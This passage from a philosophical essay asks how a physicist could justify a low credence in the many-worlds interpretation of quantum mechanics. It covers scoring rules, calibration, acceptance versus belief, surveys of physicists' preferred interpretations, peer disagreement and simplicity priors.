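| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
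| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reporting 0.5 limits the damage if many-worlds is true. But she thinks it is probably false, so she expects that report to do almost three times as badly as 0.10. In general,

expected penalty = credence × (1 − credence) + (report − credence)²

The first part doesn't depend on what she reports, and the second part is smallest when she reports her actual credence. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". A person who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to report her actual credence, even if nobody will ever calculate her score.

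The formula doesn't show that 0.10 is a good credence to have. A colleague with a credence of 0.60 expects the lowest penalty from reporting 0.60. The physicist's expected penalty also differs little between small numbers. It would be only about 0.005 higher if she reported 0.03 instead of 0.10, even though it would take real evidence to change her credence from one to the other.

Berkovitz objects that we learn little about the quality of someone's credence in a single claim by finding out whether the claim is true. A credence of 0.10 in many-worlds is compatible with many-worlds being either true or false. Someone who was certain and happened to be right also gets the best possible Brier score, which seems a poor way to judge opinions about uncertain things.

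In *Calibration*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) separates whether an attitude is reasonable from whether events vindicate it. Someone who decides to see a play because of good reviews has made a reasonable decision, even if the performance turns out to be terrible. Conversely, a lucky fanatic can have an unreasonable credence that is very accurate. The physicist may never learn whether the truth vindicates her 10%, but her colleagues can already ask whether it is reasonable.

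### Why incoherent credences do badly

Suppose the physicist has a credence of 0.10 in many-worlds and 0.95 in its denial, and doesn't notice the conflict. If the oracle is going to settle the matter, she would pay $0.10 for a ticket that returns $1 if many-worlds is true, and $0.95 for one that returns $1 if it is false. Buying both costs her $1.05, and she collects $1 whatever the oracle says, so she is sure to lose $0.05. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

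Without an oracle, this argument runs into de Finetti's problem, because nobody will ever pay out on either ticket. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who gave a version of the argument in 1926, offered a way around this by treating the sure loss as only a symptom of inconsistent preferences. If someone settles the bets, the two tickets together guarantee a dollar. The physicist values them at $1.05 when she thinks of them as two bets, and at $1.00 when she thinks of them as a dollar. This is a mistake even if no bookmaker exploits it. Berkovitz thinks that this reading misrepresents de Finetti, who cared about coherence because it is useful. But Ramsey's version can be judged as a separate argument, and it needs only imaginary bets.

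The accuracy argument does not involve bets. It compares the sum of the Brier penalties for a person's credences in many-worlds and in its denial with the sums for two coherent pairs of credences.

| Credence in many-worlds | Credence in its denial | Total penalty if true | Total penalty if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.71250 | 0.01250 |
| 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.71125 | 0.01125 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.62000 | 0.02000 |

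Subtracting half of the excess of 0.05 from each of her credences gives 0.075 and 0.925. This pair does better than her actual credences by 0.00125 whether many-worlds is true or false, so she can see that she could be more accurate without knowing which it is. On a graph with one credence on each axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the two perfectly accurate pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Her pair lies off that line, and the nearest point on the line is closer to both ends than her pair is. No other pair beats a coherent pair in both cases.

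The most obvious repair is to keep 0.10 for many-worlds and lower the other credence to 0.90. This also makes her coherent, but it would leave her less accurate than before if many-worlds is false. So the argument shows that something is wrong with her original pair, but not which coherent pair she should adopt, and her evidence might well favor the obvious repair.

The argument also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the penalty were the distance between each credence and the truth, added together. Her original pair would then get 1.85 if many-worlds is true and 0.15 if it is false. The two totals add up to 2 for any pair of credences, coherent or not, so no pair could beat another in both cases. This penalty would also encourage her to misreport, because with a credence of 0.10 she would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 0.

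Critics conclude that the argument is circular, since its defenders choose a score that favors coherent credences and then use it to show that credences should be coherent. Defenders can reply that there are independent reasons to reject the simple distance. Under that measure, someone who is 90% sure of something can expect a better score if she presents herself as certain, which is strange for a measure of accuracy. This is a fairly good reason to prefer a proper score, though it might not persuade someone who doubts that credences should obey the laws of probability.

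### Calibration

Forecasters also judge their credences by calibration. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days on which she gave a 60% chance of rain, on 80% of the days on which she gave 80%, and so on. The sceptic can object that nobody can ever check calibration for claims about quantum interpretations. If the physicist gives 10% to several such claims, no one can count how many are true.

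The objection is correct, but part of it applies to any claim taken alone. As van Fraassen points out, a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain need not be ashamed if the day stays dry. One day can't make her forecast correct or incorrect, because calibration is a property of a series of judgments. Under Spiegelhalter's favorite definition of probability, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance expects the event she is forecasting to happen on 70% of all the occasions on which she would say 70%.

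On this definition, the physicist puts many-worlds in the same group as her other 10% judgments, and people can check some of those. If she has often given 10% to claims that a new particle is real or that a colleague's experiment will work, and about a tenth of those claims turned out to be true, that is evidence that she uses the number consistently and doesn't say 10% whenever she means "almost certainly not". A short record is weak evidence, though, because even if she is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 12% chance that none of 20 independent claims she gives 10% will turn out to be true.

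A long record can also mislead. Suppose that 20 of the 200 claims to which she gave a credence of 10% came true, which matches her credence exactly. Of these 200 claims, 150 were about experiments, and 5 of those (about 3%) came true. The other 50 were about theories, and 15 of those (30%) came true. Her credence was too high for the experiments and too low for the theories, and the two errors cancelled out in the overall record.

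Van Fraassen gives a case in which the cancellation hides incoherence. On each of 100 days, a forecaster gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and hails on another 10. Exactly half of the 50% forecasts come true, as do 60 of the 200 forecasts at 30%, which is exactly 30%. Yet the forecaster is less confident of "rain, snow or hail" than of "rain or snow", which no coherent person could be.

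The remedy is to check calibration within smaller groups, but someone has to choose the groups. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, found that even if one starts from individual cases, their probabilities depend on what information is specified. Many-worlds might belong with theories in general, with theories that have no empirical advantage over their rivals, or with ideas that sounded bizarre when proposed. The physicist could have a different record in each group, and she may have no record in the group most like many-worlds. A good record on other questions is evidence of her general skill with probabilities, but only weak evidence for this particular 10%.

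The physicist could also guarantee perfect calibration without knowing any physics. Exactly one of the six options in her table is true, so if she gave each a credence of one in six, she would be perfectly calibrated whichever one it is.

This is not much of an achievement, because she would expect to lose accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, in exchange for guaranteed calibration. Van Fraassen notes that the score combines calibration with informativeness, meaning how close the credences are to 0 or 1. Six equal credences would get a total penalty of 0.833 for certain. With her actual credences, which range from 0.05 to 0.30, she expects a total penalty of 0.785.

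Van Fraassen also uses calibration to argue for coherence. He requires that people's judgments not rule out their own success in advance. Suppose the physicist gives 0.10 to each of 100 claims and 0.95 to each of their denials. If 10 of the claims are true, as calibration requires, 90 of the denials are true, not 95. She can't be calibrated on both, and we can tell this without knowing which claims are true.

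### If there is no fact of the matter

Accuracy and calibration both require that many-worlds be either true or false. Some people deny that it is. They think theories are tools for prediction, and that when two theories make exactly the same predictions, there is no further question about which one is true. De Finetti had a similar attitude to probabilistic theories. According to Berkovitz, he saw their laws as rules for forming expectations, and he rejected the idea that science aims to get closer to the truth.

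If many-worlds has no truth value, no credence fits it. A credence of 0 would mean that it is certainly false, and 0.5 would mean that it is as likely to be true as false. Denying that many-worlds has a truth value is more radical than the epistemic approaches in the physicist's table, because someone who says that the wavefunction represents information can think that their own view is true and many-worlds is false.

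The case for the radical position assumes that the rival theories make exactly the same predictions, so it is weak where their predictions differ. If X-rays from spontaneous collapse could show that many-worlds is false, then many-worlds is a claim about the world. The position is hard to accept even when applied to many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, because their supporters disagree about how many readings the detector ends up with. Anyone who says that neither side is right has to explain how there could be no fact about that number.

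Still, the physicist might not be sure. She can include this uncertainty in her credences with a device that de Finetti used for conditional probabilities. He imagined a bet that the parties call off if a certain condition fails, or a penalty that applies only if the condition holds. Let the condition be that there is a fact of the matter. Suppose her credence in that condition is 0.80, and that her credence in many-worlds, on the supposition that the condition holds, is 0.10. Her credences are then:

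- 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 that many-worlds is true
- 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 that many-worlds is false
- 0.20 that it is neither

These add up to 1, so she is coherent. Her credences that many-worlds is true and that it is false add up to only 0.80, which is allowed because "false" is no longer the only alternative to "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accuracy arguments don't have to assume that every claim is either true or false.

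The physicist now has to say which number she means by "10%". Her price for a bet on many-worlds is 0.10 if the bet is called off when there is no fact, and 0.08 if she loses the bet in that case. Alternatively, she could keep her original table, since its catch-all already covers the possibility that there is no fact. If 0.20 of the catch-all's 0.30 belongs to that possibility, her credence that many-worlds is true stays at 0.10, and her credence in it on the supposition that there is a fact is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125.

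A person can be unsure whether a sentence has a meaning and still have a credence that it is true. A traveller who hears her guide say something in a language she doesn't know can be 90% confident that it was true, although it might only have been a greeting. The physicist can likewise ask how confident she is that the sentence "many-worlds is true" expresses a truth, even if a sceptic objects that the sentence is meaningless and that nobody can suppose something meaningless for the sake of a conditional bet. If she became certain that the sentence has no truth value, her credence that it expresses a truth and her credence that it expresses a falsehood would both be 0. Suspending judgment is different, because a person who suspends judgment on many-worlds leaves open that it is true.

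## Favouring an interpretation, accepting it and believing it

Someone who says she favours the Copenhagen interpretation could have any of several attitudes to it. She might only think it is more probable than each of its rivals. She might accept it, meaning she works with it whether or not she thinks it is true. She might believe it. Or she might have named it because somebody asked, while suspending judgment on whether it is true. Surveys of physicists often don't distinguish between these attitudes, so it is hard to infer anyone's credences from the results.

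### Ranking an interpretation first

Suppose a list contains eight interpretations, exactly one of which is true. Someone gives the first a credence of 0.30 and each of the other seven 0.10. She favours the first, since she considers it three times as probable as any rival, but she is also 70% confident that it is false.

When there are eight options, a person's favorite can have a credence just above 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125, so we can infer little about how confident they are from which one they favor. The physicist who gives many-worlds 10% has a credence of 0.25 in Copenhagen, more than in any other interpretation on her list. She would name Copenhagen as her favorite in a poll, although she thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that it is false.

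"Best" can also mean something other than "most probable". One interpretation might be best for teaching students or for suggesting new experiments. Another might be the simplest, though people disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth.

### The *Nature* survey

In 2025 *Nature* ran what Gibney describes as the largest survey ever on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. It emailed researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and invited people who attended a centenary meeting on Heligoland. Gizmodo gives the number contacted as 15,582. Of these, 1,101 (about 7%) responded. *Nature* asked which option "provides the best interpretation of quantum phenomena and interactions".

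| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic or information-based approaches | 17% |
| Many-worlds or consistent histories | 15% |
| Bohmian | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |
| Superdeterministic theories | 1% |
| Retrocausal theories | Under 1% |
| Some other interpretation | 10% |
| None of these, or unknown | 4% |
| No need for an interpretation | 2% |

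Relational quantum mechanics is another epistemic approach, in which a quantum state describes only how one system relates to another. In superdeterministic theories, experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the system they measure. In retrocausal theories, later events can influence earlier ones.

*Nature* then asked how confident respondents were in their answer, and offered three levels:

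- "Confident" was for people who would say "I think this is the correct interpretation."
- "Fairly confident" was for people who would call their choice "an adequate interpretation".
- "Not confident" was for people who considered their choice "just the best interpretation I am aware of", and also for those who found it "useful as a tool in certain situations".

Only 24% of respondents thought their choice was correct. The descriptions of the three levels refer to different attitudes, although the labels look like steps on one scale. The first describes belief. The second is closer to acceptance, because a person can be certain that an interpretation is adequate without thinking it is true. The third covers both people who merely rank an interpretation first and people who use it for some purposes. So the other 76% did not necessarily have low credences in their favourites. A physicist with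 a credence of 0.60 in many-worlds might reasonably have chosen any of the three levels.

*Nature* published a correction on 12 August 2025. The survey had combined many-worlds in one answer with consistent histories, an approach that works out which questions about a quantum system can be asked together without contradiction. The journal had grouped them because it thought both involve branching into different worlds, but consistent histories doesn't. Three respondents had written that they preferred consistent histories, and none of them had chosen the combined answer. Other supporters of consistent histories may have chosen it without writing anything.

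A second large survey listed the two approaches separately. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people recruited through *Physics Magazine* and the American Physical Society. Many-worlds was chosen by 11.0% and consistent histories by 5.2%. If *Nature*'s respondents divided in the same proportion, only about 10% of them favored many-worlds.

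About 58% of *Nature*'s respondents thought that experimental results would help to decide between viable approaches. Three-quarters expected a more complete theory to supersede quantum theory, although most also thought that elements of it would survive. Someone who expects quantum theory to be superseded can still call many-worlds the correct interpretation, if she means that it describes what the world would be like if quantum mechanics were right. Her expectation is harder to reconcile with the belief that many-worlds is true of the actual world.

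People who gave the same answer also didn't always agree about what it meant. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction represents something real and 63% said it only gives information about the probabilities of results. *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits in the double-slit experiment. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless. "Yes" fits many-worlds, but many followers of Copenhagen and spontaneous collapse gave that answer too. A credence needs a single definite claim, and the 36% for Copenhagen doesn't measure support for one.

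### Do physicists' preferences change?

Physicists have polled one another on this subject since at least 1997. The table shows how many people answered and how much support two of the interpretations received.

| Poll | Answers | Copenhagen | Bohmian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference in Maryland, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Conference in Traunkirchen, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 0% |
| Conference in Bielefeld, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
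| Eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| Black-hole conference in Copenhagen, 2024 | 81 | 28% | 4% |
| Czech research institutions, 2025 | 30 | 60% | 23% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 1,101 | 36% | 7% |
| *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | 1,675 | 36% | 6% |

Max Tegmark's 1997 poll put many-worlds in second place with 17%, and he saw a striking shift away from Copenhagen. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) reported a similar 18% for many-worlds in Traunkirchen and no votes for the Bohmian approach. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) reported results from the same questionnaire in Bielefeld, where the Bohmian approach won easily.

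Norsen and Nelson conclude that these polls, including their own, mostly show who was invited. Several organizers of the Bielefeld meeting were prominent Bohmians, while Zeilinger, a leading supporter of a modern form of Copenhagen, had helped organize the one in Traunkirchen. Nobody takes the difference between the polls as evidence that the field converted to Bohmian mechanics in two years.

Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025), in *Has Anything Changed?*, review the polls since 1997 and add the Czech one. They argue that preferences have been fairly stable and that the big swings come from sampling. Their own poll is weak evidence for this because only 30 people answered the question about interpretations, so the 60% for Copenhagen represents 18 people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2025) list the poll's results in *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*.

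The case for stability is stronger if one looks only at broad groups of physicists. In *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics* (Sivasundaram and Nielsen, 2016), 39% of the university physicists surveyed chose Copenhagen, and 36% of respondents did so in both of the large surveys of 2025. Gibney suggests that epistemic approaches may have become more popular, since their share rose from about 7% in the 2016 survey to 17% in *Nature*'s. But 24% had already chosen information-based interpretations in Traunkirchen in 2011, so differences in who was surveyed and how answers were categorised could also explain the rise.

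The share of physicists without a preference also varies between polls. It was 36% in the 2016 survey. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), which covers the 2024 conference, 33% had no opinion. Fewer than 10% of *Nature*'s respondents declined to express a view, but CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) points out that physicists with no interest in the subject may not have replied.

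### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is an account of science on which a physicist can use the Copenhagen interpretation every day without believing it and still do everything that science requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on this view, science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, which roughly means that everything they say about observable things and events is true. Scientific realists think that science aims at theories that are also true about things nobody can observe.

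For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to keep using it to deal with new phenomena. That commitment is a kind of bet that the theory will succeed. Someone who strongly accepts a theory will explain things and answer questions as if it were true.

Constructive empiricists think a theory's claims about unobservable things are either true or false, so they can agree that there is a fact about whether many worlds exist. Van Fraassen calls a person who accepts a theory without believing it true or false a "scientific agnostic", and a person who believes it a "scientific gnostic". He thinks a gnostic's belief goes beyond what science requires, but he doesn't forbid it, because constructive empiricism is about the aim of science and not about what individuals should believe.

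Credence in an interpretation's empirical adequacy can be much higher than credence in its truth. Many-worlds makes the same predictions as the Bohmian and epistemic approaches, so its predictions are correct if any of the three is true. The physicist's credence that many-worlds is empirically adequate should therefore be at least 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40, four times her credence that it is true.

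It could be higher still, because van Fraassen counts only observable events that actually happen. If nobody ever performs Deutsch's test, which involves reversing an observer's measurement, many-worlds would fit all those events even if measurements cause collapse. A physicist sure that nobody will ever perform the test could therefore add her 0.25 credence in Copenhagen, bringing the total to 0.65.

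This means the belief involved in acceptance can't explain why someone accepts many-worlds rather than Bohmian mechanics. If she knows the two make the same predictions, she should be equally confident that each is empirically adequate. The difference must lie in the commitment, which can depend on what she is working on. Carlo Rovelli, the founder of relational quantum mechanics, told Gibney that he wouldn't need anything beyond Copenhagen for everyday laboratory work, but that it isn't enough for deeper thought experiments. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that it can be rational to work on an interpretation before experiments can separate it from its rivals, as long as the work keeps producing new models or pointing to new tests.

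The philosopher Gideon Rosen has shown why constructive empiricists should avoid one common argument for believing only that a theory is empirically adequate. The argument is that the evidence can't decide between empirically equivalent theories, so believing any of them is irrational. But present evidence also can't decide between "this theory fits everything observable, past and future" and "this theory fits everything observed so far". If that made belief irrational, it would rule out believing that a theory is empirically adequate, which van Fraassen himself includes in acceptance.

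Van Fraassen's better argument is that believing a theory to be empirically adequate is less risky than believing it to be true, and that taking the smaller risk doesn't oblige anyone to take the larger one. This seems right, but it shows only that the physicist may stop at acceptance.

Acceptance may not require even that much belief. The philosopher Richard Healey objects that scientists accept theories they know to be limited. The *Nature* survey seems to support Healey, since three-quarters of respondents expected something to supersede quantum theory, which can't describe gravity. Many of them presumably use it every day without thinking that it gets every observable event right. Constructive empiricists could reply that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is adequate for a certain range of phenomena, such as those in which gravity doesn't matter.

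### When a credence amounts to belief

On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, a person should believe a claim if and only if her rational credence in it is high enough. The threshold must be above one half, but philosophers do not agree on where it lies. In the simplest version, a high credence is belief, a low one is disbelief and anything in the middle is suspension of judgment.

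The physicist has a credence of 0.90 that many-worlds is false. If the threshold is 0.90, she disbelieves many-worlds, and if it is 0.95, she suspends judgment.

Low thresholds also lead to contradictions. If the threshold is 0.70, for example, the contradiction comes from how confident she is that each option on her list is false.

| Option | Credence that it is false |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.75 |
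| Epistemic approaches | 0.80 |
| Many-worlds | 0.90 |
| Bohmian | 0.90 |
| Spontaneous collapse | 0.95 |
| None of these | 0.70 |

All six credences reach the threshold, so she believes that each option is false. Yet she is certain that one of them is true. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because someone can believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

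A threshold of 0.96 would avoid the contradiction here, but the contradiction would return if she divided her options more finely. With 100 equally probable options, for example, she would be 99% confident that each was false. With a threshold of 1, people would believe only what they are certain of. Some philosophers prefer to tolerate the contradiction, and compare it to that of a careful author who believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

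### What it takes to suspend judgment

Suspending judgment is more than having no opinion. A three-year-old neither believes nor disbelieves general relativity, but she isn't suspending judgment on it, because she has never considered it. Someone who neither believes nor disbelieves a claim and also has a middling credence in it may still not be suspending judgment. Brössel and Eder explain why in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, using an example from the philosopher Andrew del Rio.

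An urn contains some marbles, each red or blue. Nobody knows how many there are, how they got there or how someone will draw them. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment on whether the first marble drawn will be blue, whether all the marbles drawn will be blue, and whether any will.

Suppose someone has, for each of ten draws, a credence of 0.50 that it will be blue, and treats the draws as independent. Her credence that all ten will be blue is 0.50^10, or about 0.001, and her credence that at least one will be is about 0.999. If all three credences count as suspending judgement, then "middling" has to cover almost everything between 0 and 1, and hardly any credence is high enough for belief.

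Brössel and Eder propose that people don't rely on a single way of reasoning from evidence to credences. They have several strategies, and they give each a weight according to how much they trust it. The weights add up to 1, and

overall credence = sum of (weight × credence recommended by the strategy)

What attitude a person has then depends on whether the strategies agree. Only strategies with a positive weight count.

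- She believes the claim if all of them recommend a high credence.
- She disbelieves it if all of them recommend a low credence.
- She strongly suspends judgment if all of them recommend a middling credence, as with a fair coin.
- She weakly suspends judgment if some recommend a high credence and others a low one.

They also describe doubtful belief, in which some strategies recommend a high credence and the rest a middling one. Doubtful disbelief is the same with low credences in place of high ones.

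Two people can have the same credence but different attitudes. Suppose that "high" means at least 0.80 and "low" means at most 0.20. One physicist has three equally weighted strategies that recommend credences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in many-worlds. Her overall credence is 0.10, and she disbelieves it. A second physicist gives a weight of 0.10 to a strategy of taking the Schrödinger equation at face value, which recommends 0.82, and a weight of 0.90 to a strategy of distrusting unobservable worlds, which recommends 0.02. Her overall credence is also 0.10 (0.082 + 0.018), but she weakly suspends judgment.

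The proposal deals well with the urn, where different guesses about the marbles call for very different credences. But it has a drawback, which Brössel and Eder acknowledge, in that someone can be at least as confident that some marble will be blue as that some tossed coin will land heads, and yet believe only the claim about the coin. A strategy with a tiny weight can also make a big difference. If the first physicist gave a weight of 0.001 to a strategy that recommended 0.50, she would no longer disbelieve many-worlds.

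The weights are another difficulty, because they are supposed to depend on how accurate each strategy has been. Two strategies that disagree only about empirically equivalent theories have predicted the same observations, so their records on those theories give no reason to weight one more than the other.

Some philosophers represent a neutral stance by a range of credences, which may include 0. Others don't think that suspending judgment is a matter of credences at all. Jane Friedman holds that it is having an inquiring attitude to a question, with the goal of finding out the answer. On her view, a physicist who is neutral about many-worlds but has given up trying to find out whether it is true isn't suspending judgment.

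In *Being Neutral*, McGrath thinks people use one name for three different things. Agnosticism is a neutral attitude that depends on how strong the person's evidence is now. Suspending judgment, in his strict sense, is putting off a judgment, usually until some condition is met. Having an inquiring attitude means aiming to learn the answer.

In one of his examples, a patient has suspicious spots on her skin. Similar spots have always turned out to be harmless, so she has good reason to think these are too. But she will get a definitive test result in a few days, which gives her a reason to put off judging until then. Her credence that the spots are harmless could be quite high in the meantime.

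The example fits the physicist rather well. If she is one of the 58% who expect experiments to help, she has a reason to put off judging many-worlds that a colleague with the same credence might not have. That reason is stronger for spontaneous collapse, which detectors can test now, than for the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics. If she thinks that no evidence will ever settle that choice, she can still be agnostic about it, but she has no evidence to wait for.

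### Is 15% support a reason for a 15% credence?

The share of physicists who choose an interpretation isn't the probability that it's true, so the physicist couldn't defend her 10% just by pointing out that 15% of *Nature*'s respondents and 11% of *Physics Magazine*'s chose many-worlds. If 100 physicists all had a credence of 0.30 in Copenhagen, 0.25 in many-worlds and less in each other interpretation, many-worlds would get no votes, even though they all considered it a serious possibility.

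A 15% share is also compatible with very different opinions among the voters, as these invented cases show.

| Credence of the 15% who choose many-worlds | Credence of the other 85% | Average credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.152 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.305 |

Afshordi and colleagues asked which interpretation was "most likely to be correct". That wording is closer to a question about credence than *Nature*'s "best", but the answers still show only each person's first choice.

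Even if someone collected the actual credences, the physicist would need a reason to adopt the average. Philosophers call the simplest case peer disagreement. Peers have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Suppose the physicist and the colleague who says 60% are peers. Some philosophers think each should move toward the other, because each has as much reason to suspect herself of a mistake as to suspect the other. Others reply that if one of them has assessed the evidence correctly, she shouldn't abandon her judgment because her peer made an error.

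If they decide to compromise, they could take the plain average of 0.10 and 0.60, which is 0.35. They could also take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds and gives a credence of about 0.29. The two methods give different results when new evidence arrives. Suppose the evidence favors many-worlds over its denial with a likelihood ratio of 2, and both parties accept that figure.

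| Method | Combine first, then use the evidence | Use the evidence first, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the credences | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the plain average, the result depends on whether the two people talked before or after seeing the evidence, even though the order seems irrelevant. This counts in favor of the geometric mean, although neither method shows that combining two poorly supported opinions makes them well supported.

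They might also give the better judge more weight. Brössel and Eder compare their weighted strategies to the way a layperson listens more to experts with better track records. But as with calibration, no one has a track record of judging quantum interpretations.

#### Opinions that are not independent

A survey is evidence for many-worlds only if its result was more probable given that many-worlds is true than given that it is false. Suppose each of *Nature*'s 1,101 respondents had a 16% chance of choosing many-worlds if it is true and a 12% chance if it is false. About 165 chose it. If all the respondents decided independently, the likelihood ratio is about 50 in favor of many-worlds, which would be strong evidence.

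If the chances were instead 18% with many-worlds true and 14% with it false, the same 165 votes would count against it by about 22 to 1, because 15% is closer to 14% than to 18%. Nobody knows the real chances, or whether they differ at all.

The respondents also didn't make up their minds independently. Jedlička and colleagues point out that Copenhagen is the default in university courses, and that many physicists who never specialize in the subject probably still prefer it. If shared teachers and textbooks made the 1,101 answers only as informative as 11 independent answers split in the same proportions, the likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to about 1.04, which is practically no evidence.

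People's more general outlooks also affect their answers. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 87 people chose both many-worlds and the view that a multiverse explains why the constants of nature permit life. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 36 people would have chosen both. The same good reasons may support both ideas, or some people may be more comfortable with unobservable universes. In Traunkirchen, 58% of those who answered said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice of interpretation.

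#### Asking the specialists

There may be a case for counting only people who have studied the question, since Sivasundaram and Nielsen found that only a minority of physicists were familiar with the basic concepts of quantum foundations. In *Nature*'s survey, 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with 36% of all respondents and almost half of the experimentalists.

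The specialists may know about problems that other physicists have missed. They may also have been dissatisfied with Copenhagen before they became specialists, since someone who is satisfied with it has less reason to go into quantum foundations. The Bohmian approach got 0% in Traunkirchen and 63% in Bielefeld, so the results also depend on which specialists one asks.

The physicist also has to avoid counting the same arguments twice. If she has already studied the case for many-worlds, learning that it persuaded some of her colleagues tells her only a little more about how good it is. Someone who hasn't studied it learns more, because the survey shows that a substantial minority of informed people take many-worlds seriously. This gives such a person a reason not to assign it one chance in a million merely because it sounds absurd. It also gives the physicist who puts 0.98 on the Bohmian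 approach a reason to ask what she knows that most of her colleagues don't. But it doesn't give either of them a reason to choose 15% over 5% or 30%.

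## Where a low but non-negligible credence comes from

Experiments alone can't tell the physicist to give many-worlds 10%. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, her posterior odds between two theories are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If both theories give the evidence the same probability, the ratio is 1, so

posterior odds = prior odds × 1 = prior odds

If many-worlds and the Bohmian approach agree about every possible observation, no observation will change a physicist's odds between them. A physicist who starts at 1 to 1 will stay there, and so will one who starts at 20 to 1 for many-worlds.

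For most scientific claims, evidence gradually brings the credences of people with different priors closer together. Suppose one person starts with odds of 100 to 1 for a claim and another with 100 to 1 against it. Evidence that favors the claim with a likelihood ratio of a million would move their odds to 100 million to 1 and 10,000 to 1 for the claim, so both would be nearly certain of it. If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their credences stay at about 0.99 and 0.01.

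Evidence against a third theory, such as spontaneous collapse, can still raise the combined credence in the other two. But how that credence is divided between them depends entirely on the prior, unless their likelihoods actually differ. Adlam and Barandes believe they do, because they think many-worlds can't account for the Born rule.

### A conspiracy that fits the data

Someone could build a theory to copy the predictions of many-worlds. It would have only one world, whose particles follow ordinary deterministic laws and never affect anything far away instantly. In this theory, the universe began in a state that makes every measurement anyone performs agree with quantum mechanics. When an experimenter sends a silver atom through a magnet, that initial state has already determined both the magnet angle she chooses and a property of the atom that gives the right result for that angle. This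 is an extreme case of a superdeterministic theory.

The likelihood ratio between this theory and many-worlds is 1 by design, yet few people would find them equally credible. Anyone who prefers many-worlds must have a reason other than the data, and the obvious one is simplicity.

In *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (2020), Eddy Keming Chen argues that a superdeterministic theory would need an initial condition that coordinates particles with every method experimenters might use to choose their settings, however little those methods have in common. He doesn't object to special initial conditions as such, since many physicists explain the direction of time by saying that the universe began with low entropy. But that condition is easy to state and explains a great deal. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022), he adds that the superdeterministic condition would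 have to contain as much information as the experimental arrangements and the correlations it is meant to explain. He therefore gives superdeterminism a much lower prior than Bohmian mechanics or spontaneous collapse, though not zero.

Hossenfelder and Palmer reply in *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019) that such arguments assume the permitted initial states have no simple mathematical description. They are right that this is an assumption, and finding such a description would be a good reason to raise the theory's prior. Until someone does, a low prior seems fair. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) argues that even a simple description wouldn't remove the conspiracy, because nature would still systematically mislead experimenters about which experiments they can do. Such a theory also weakens the experimental evidence for it.

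Weinstein (2008), in *Nonlocality without nonlocality*, raises another problem. Quantum mechanics also explains things that have nothing to do with measurement, such as why matter is stable. If the true laws were classical and only the initial conditions were special, physicists would lose those explanations.

Computer scientists have a formal way to penalize complexity. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a prior based on the work of Ray Solomonoff. One writes each theory as a computer program, finds the length K of the shortest version in bits, and gives the theory a weight of

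2^(−K)

Each extra bit in a program halves the program's weight. The conspiracy would need a huge program if it had to list the position of every particle. A shorter program could calculate the quantum predictions and then choose initial positions to match. But it would have to contain quantum mechanics, the classical laws and a definition of "measurement", so it would probably still be longer than a program for quantum mechanics alone. Even 20 extra bits would make the odds about a million to one against the conspiracy.

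This method is less useful for comparing serious interpretations, because a program's length depends on the programming language. If the Bohmian guiding equation took ten extra bits in one language and two in another, the odds against the Bohmian approach would be 1,024 to 1 in the first and 4 to 1 in the second. The choice of language matters less as the descriptions get longer, but that doesn't help when they differ by only a few bits.

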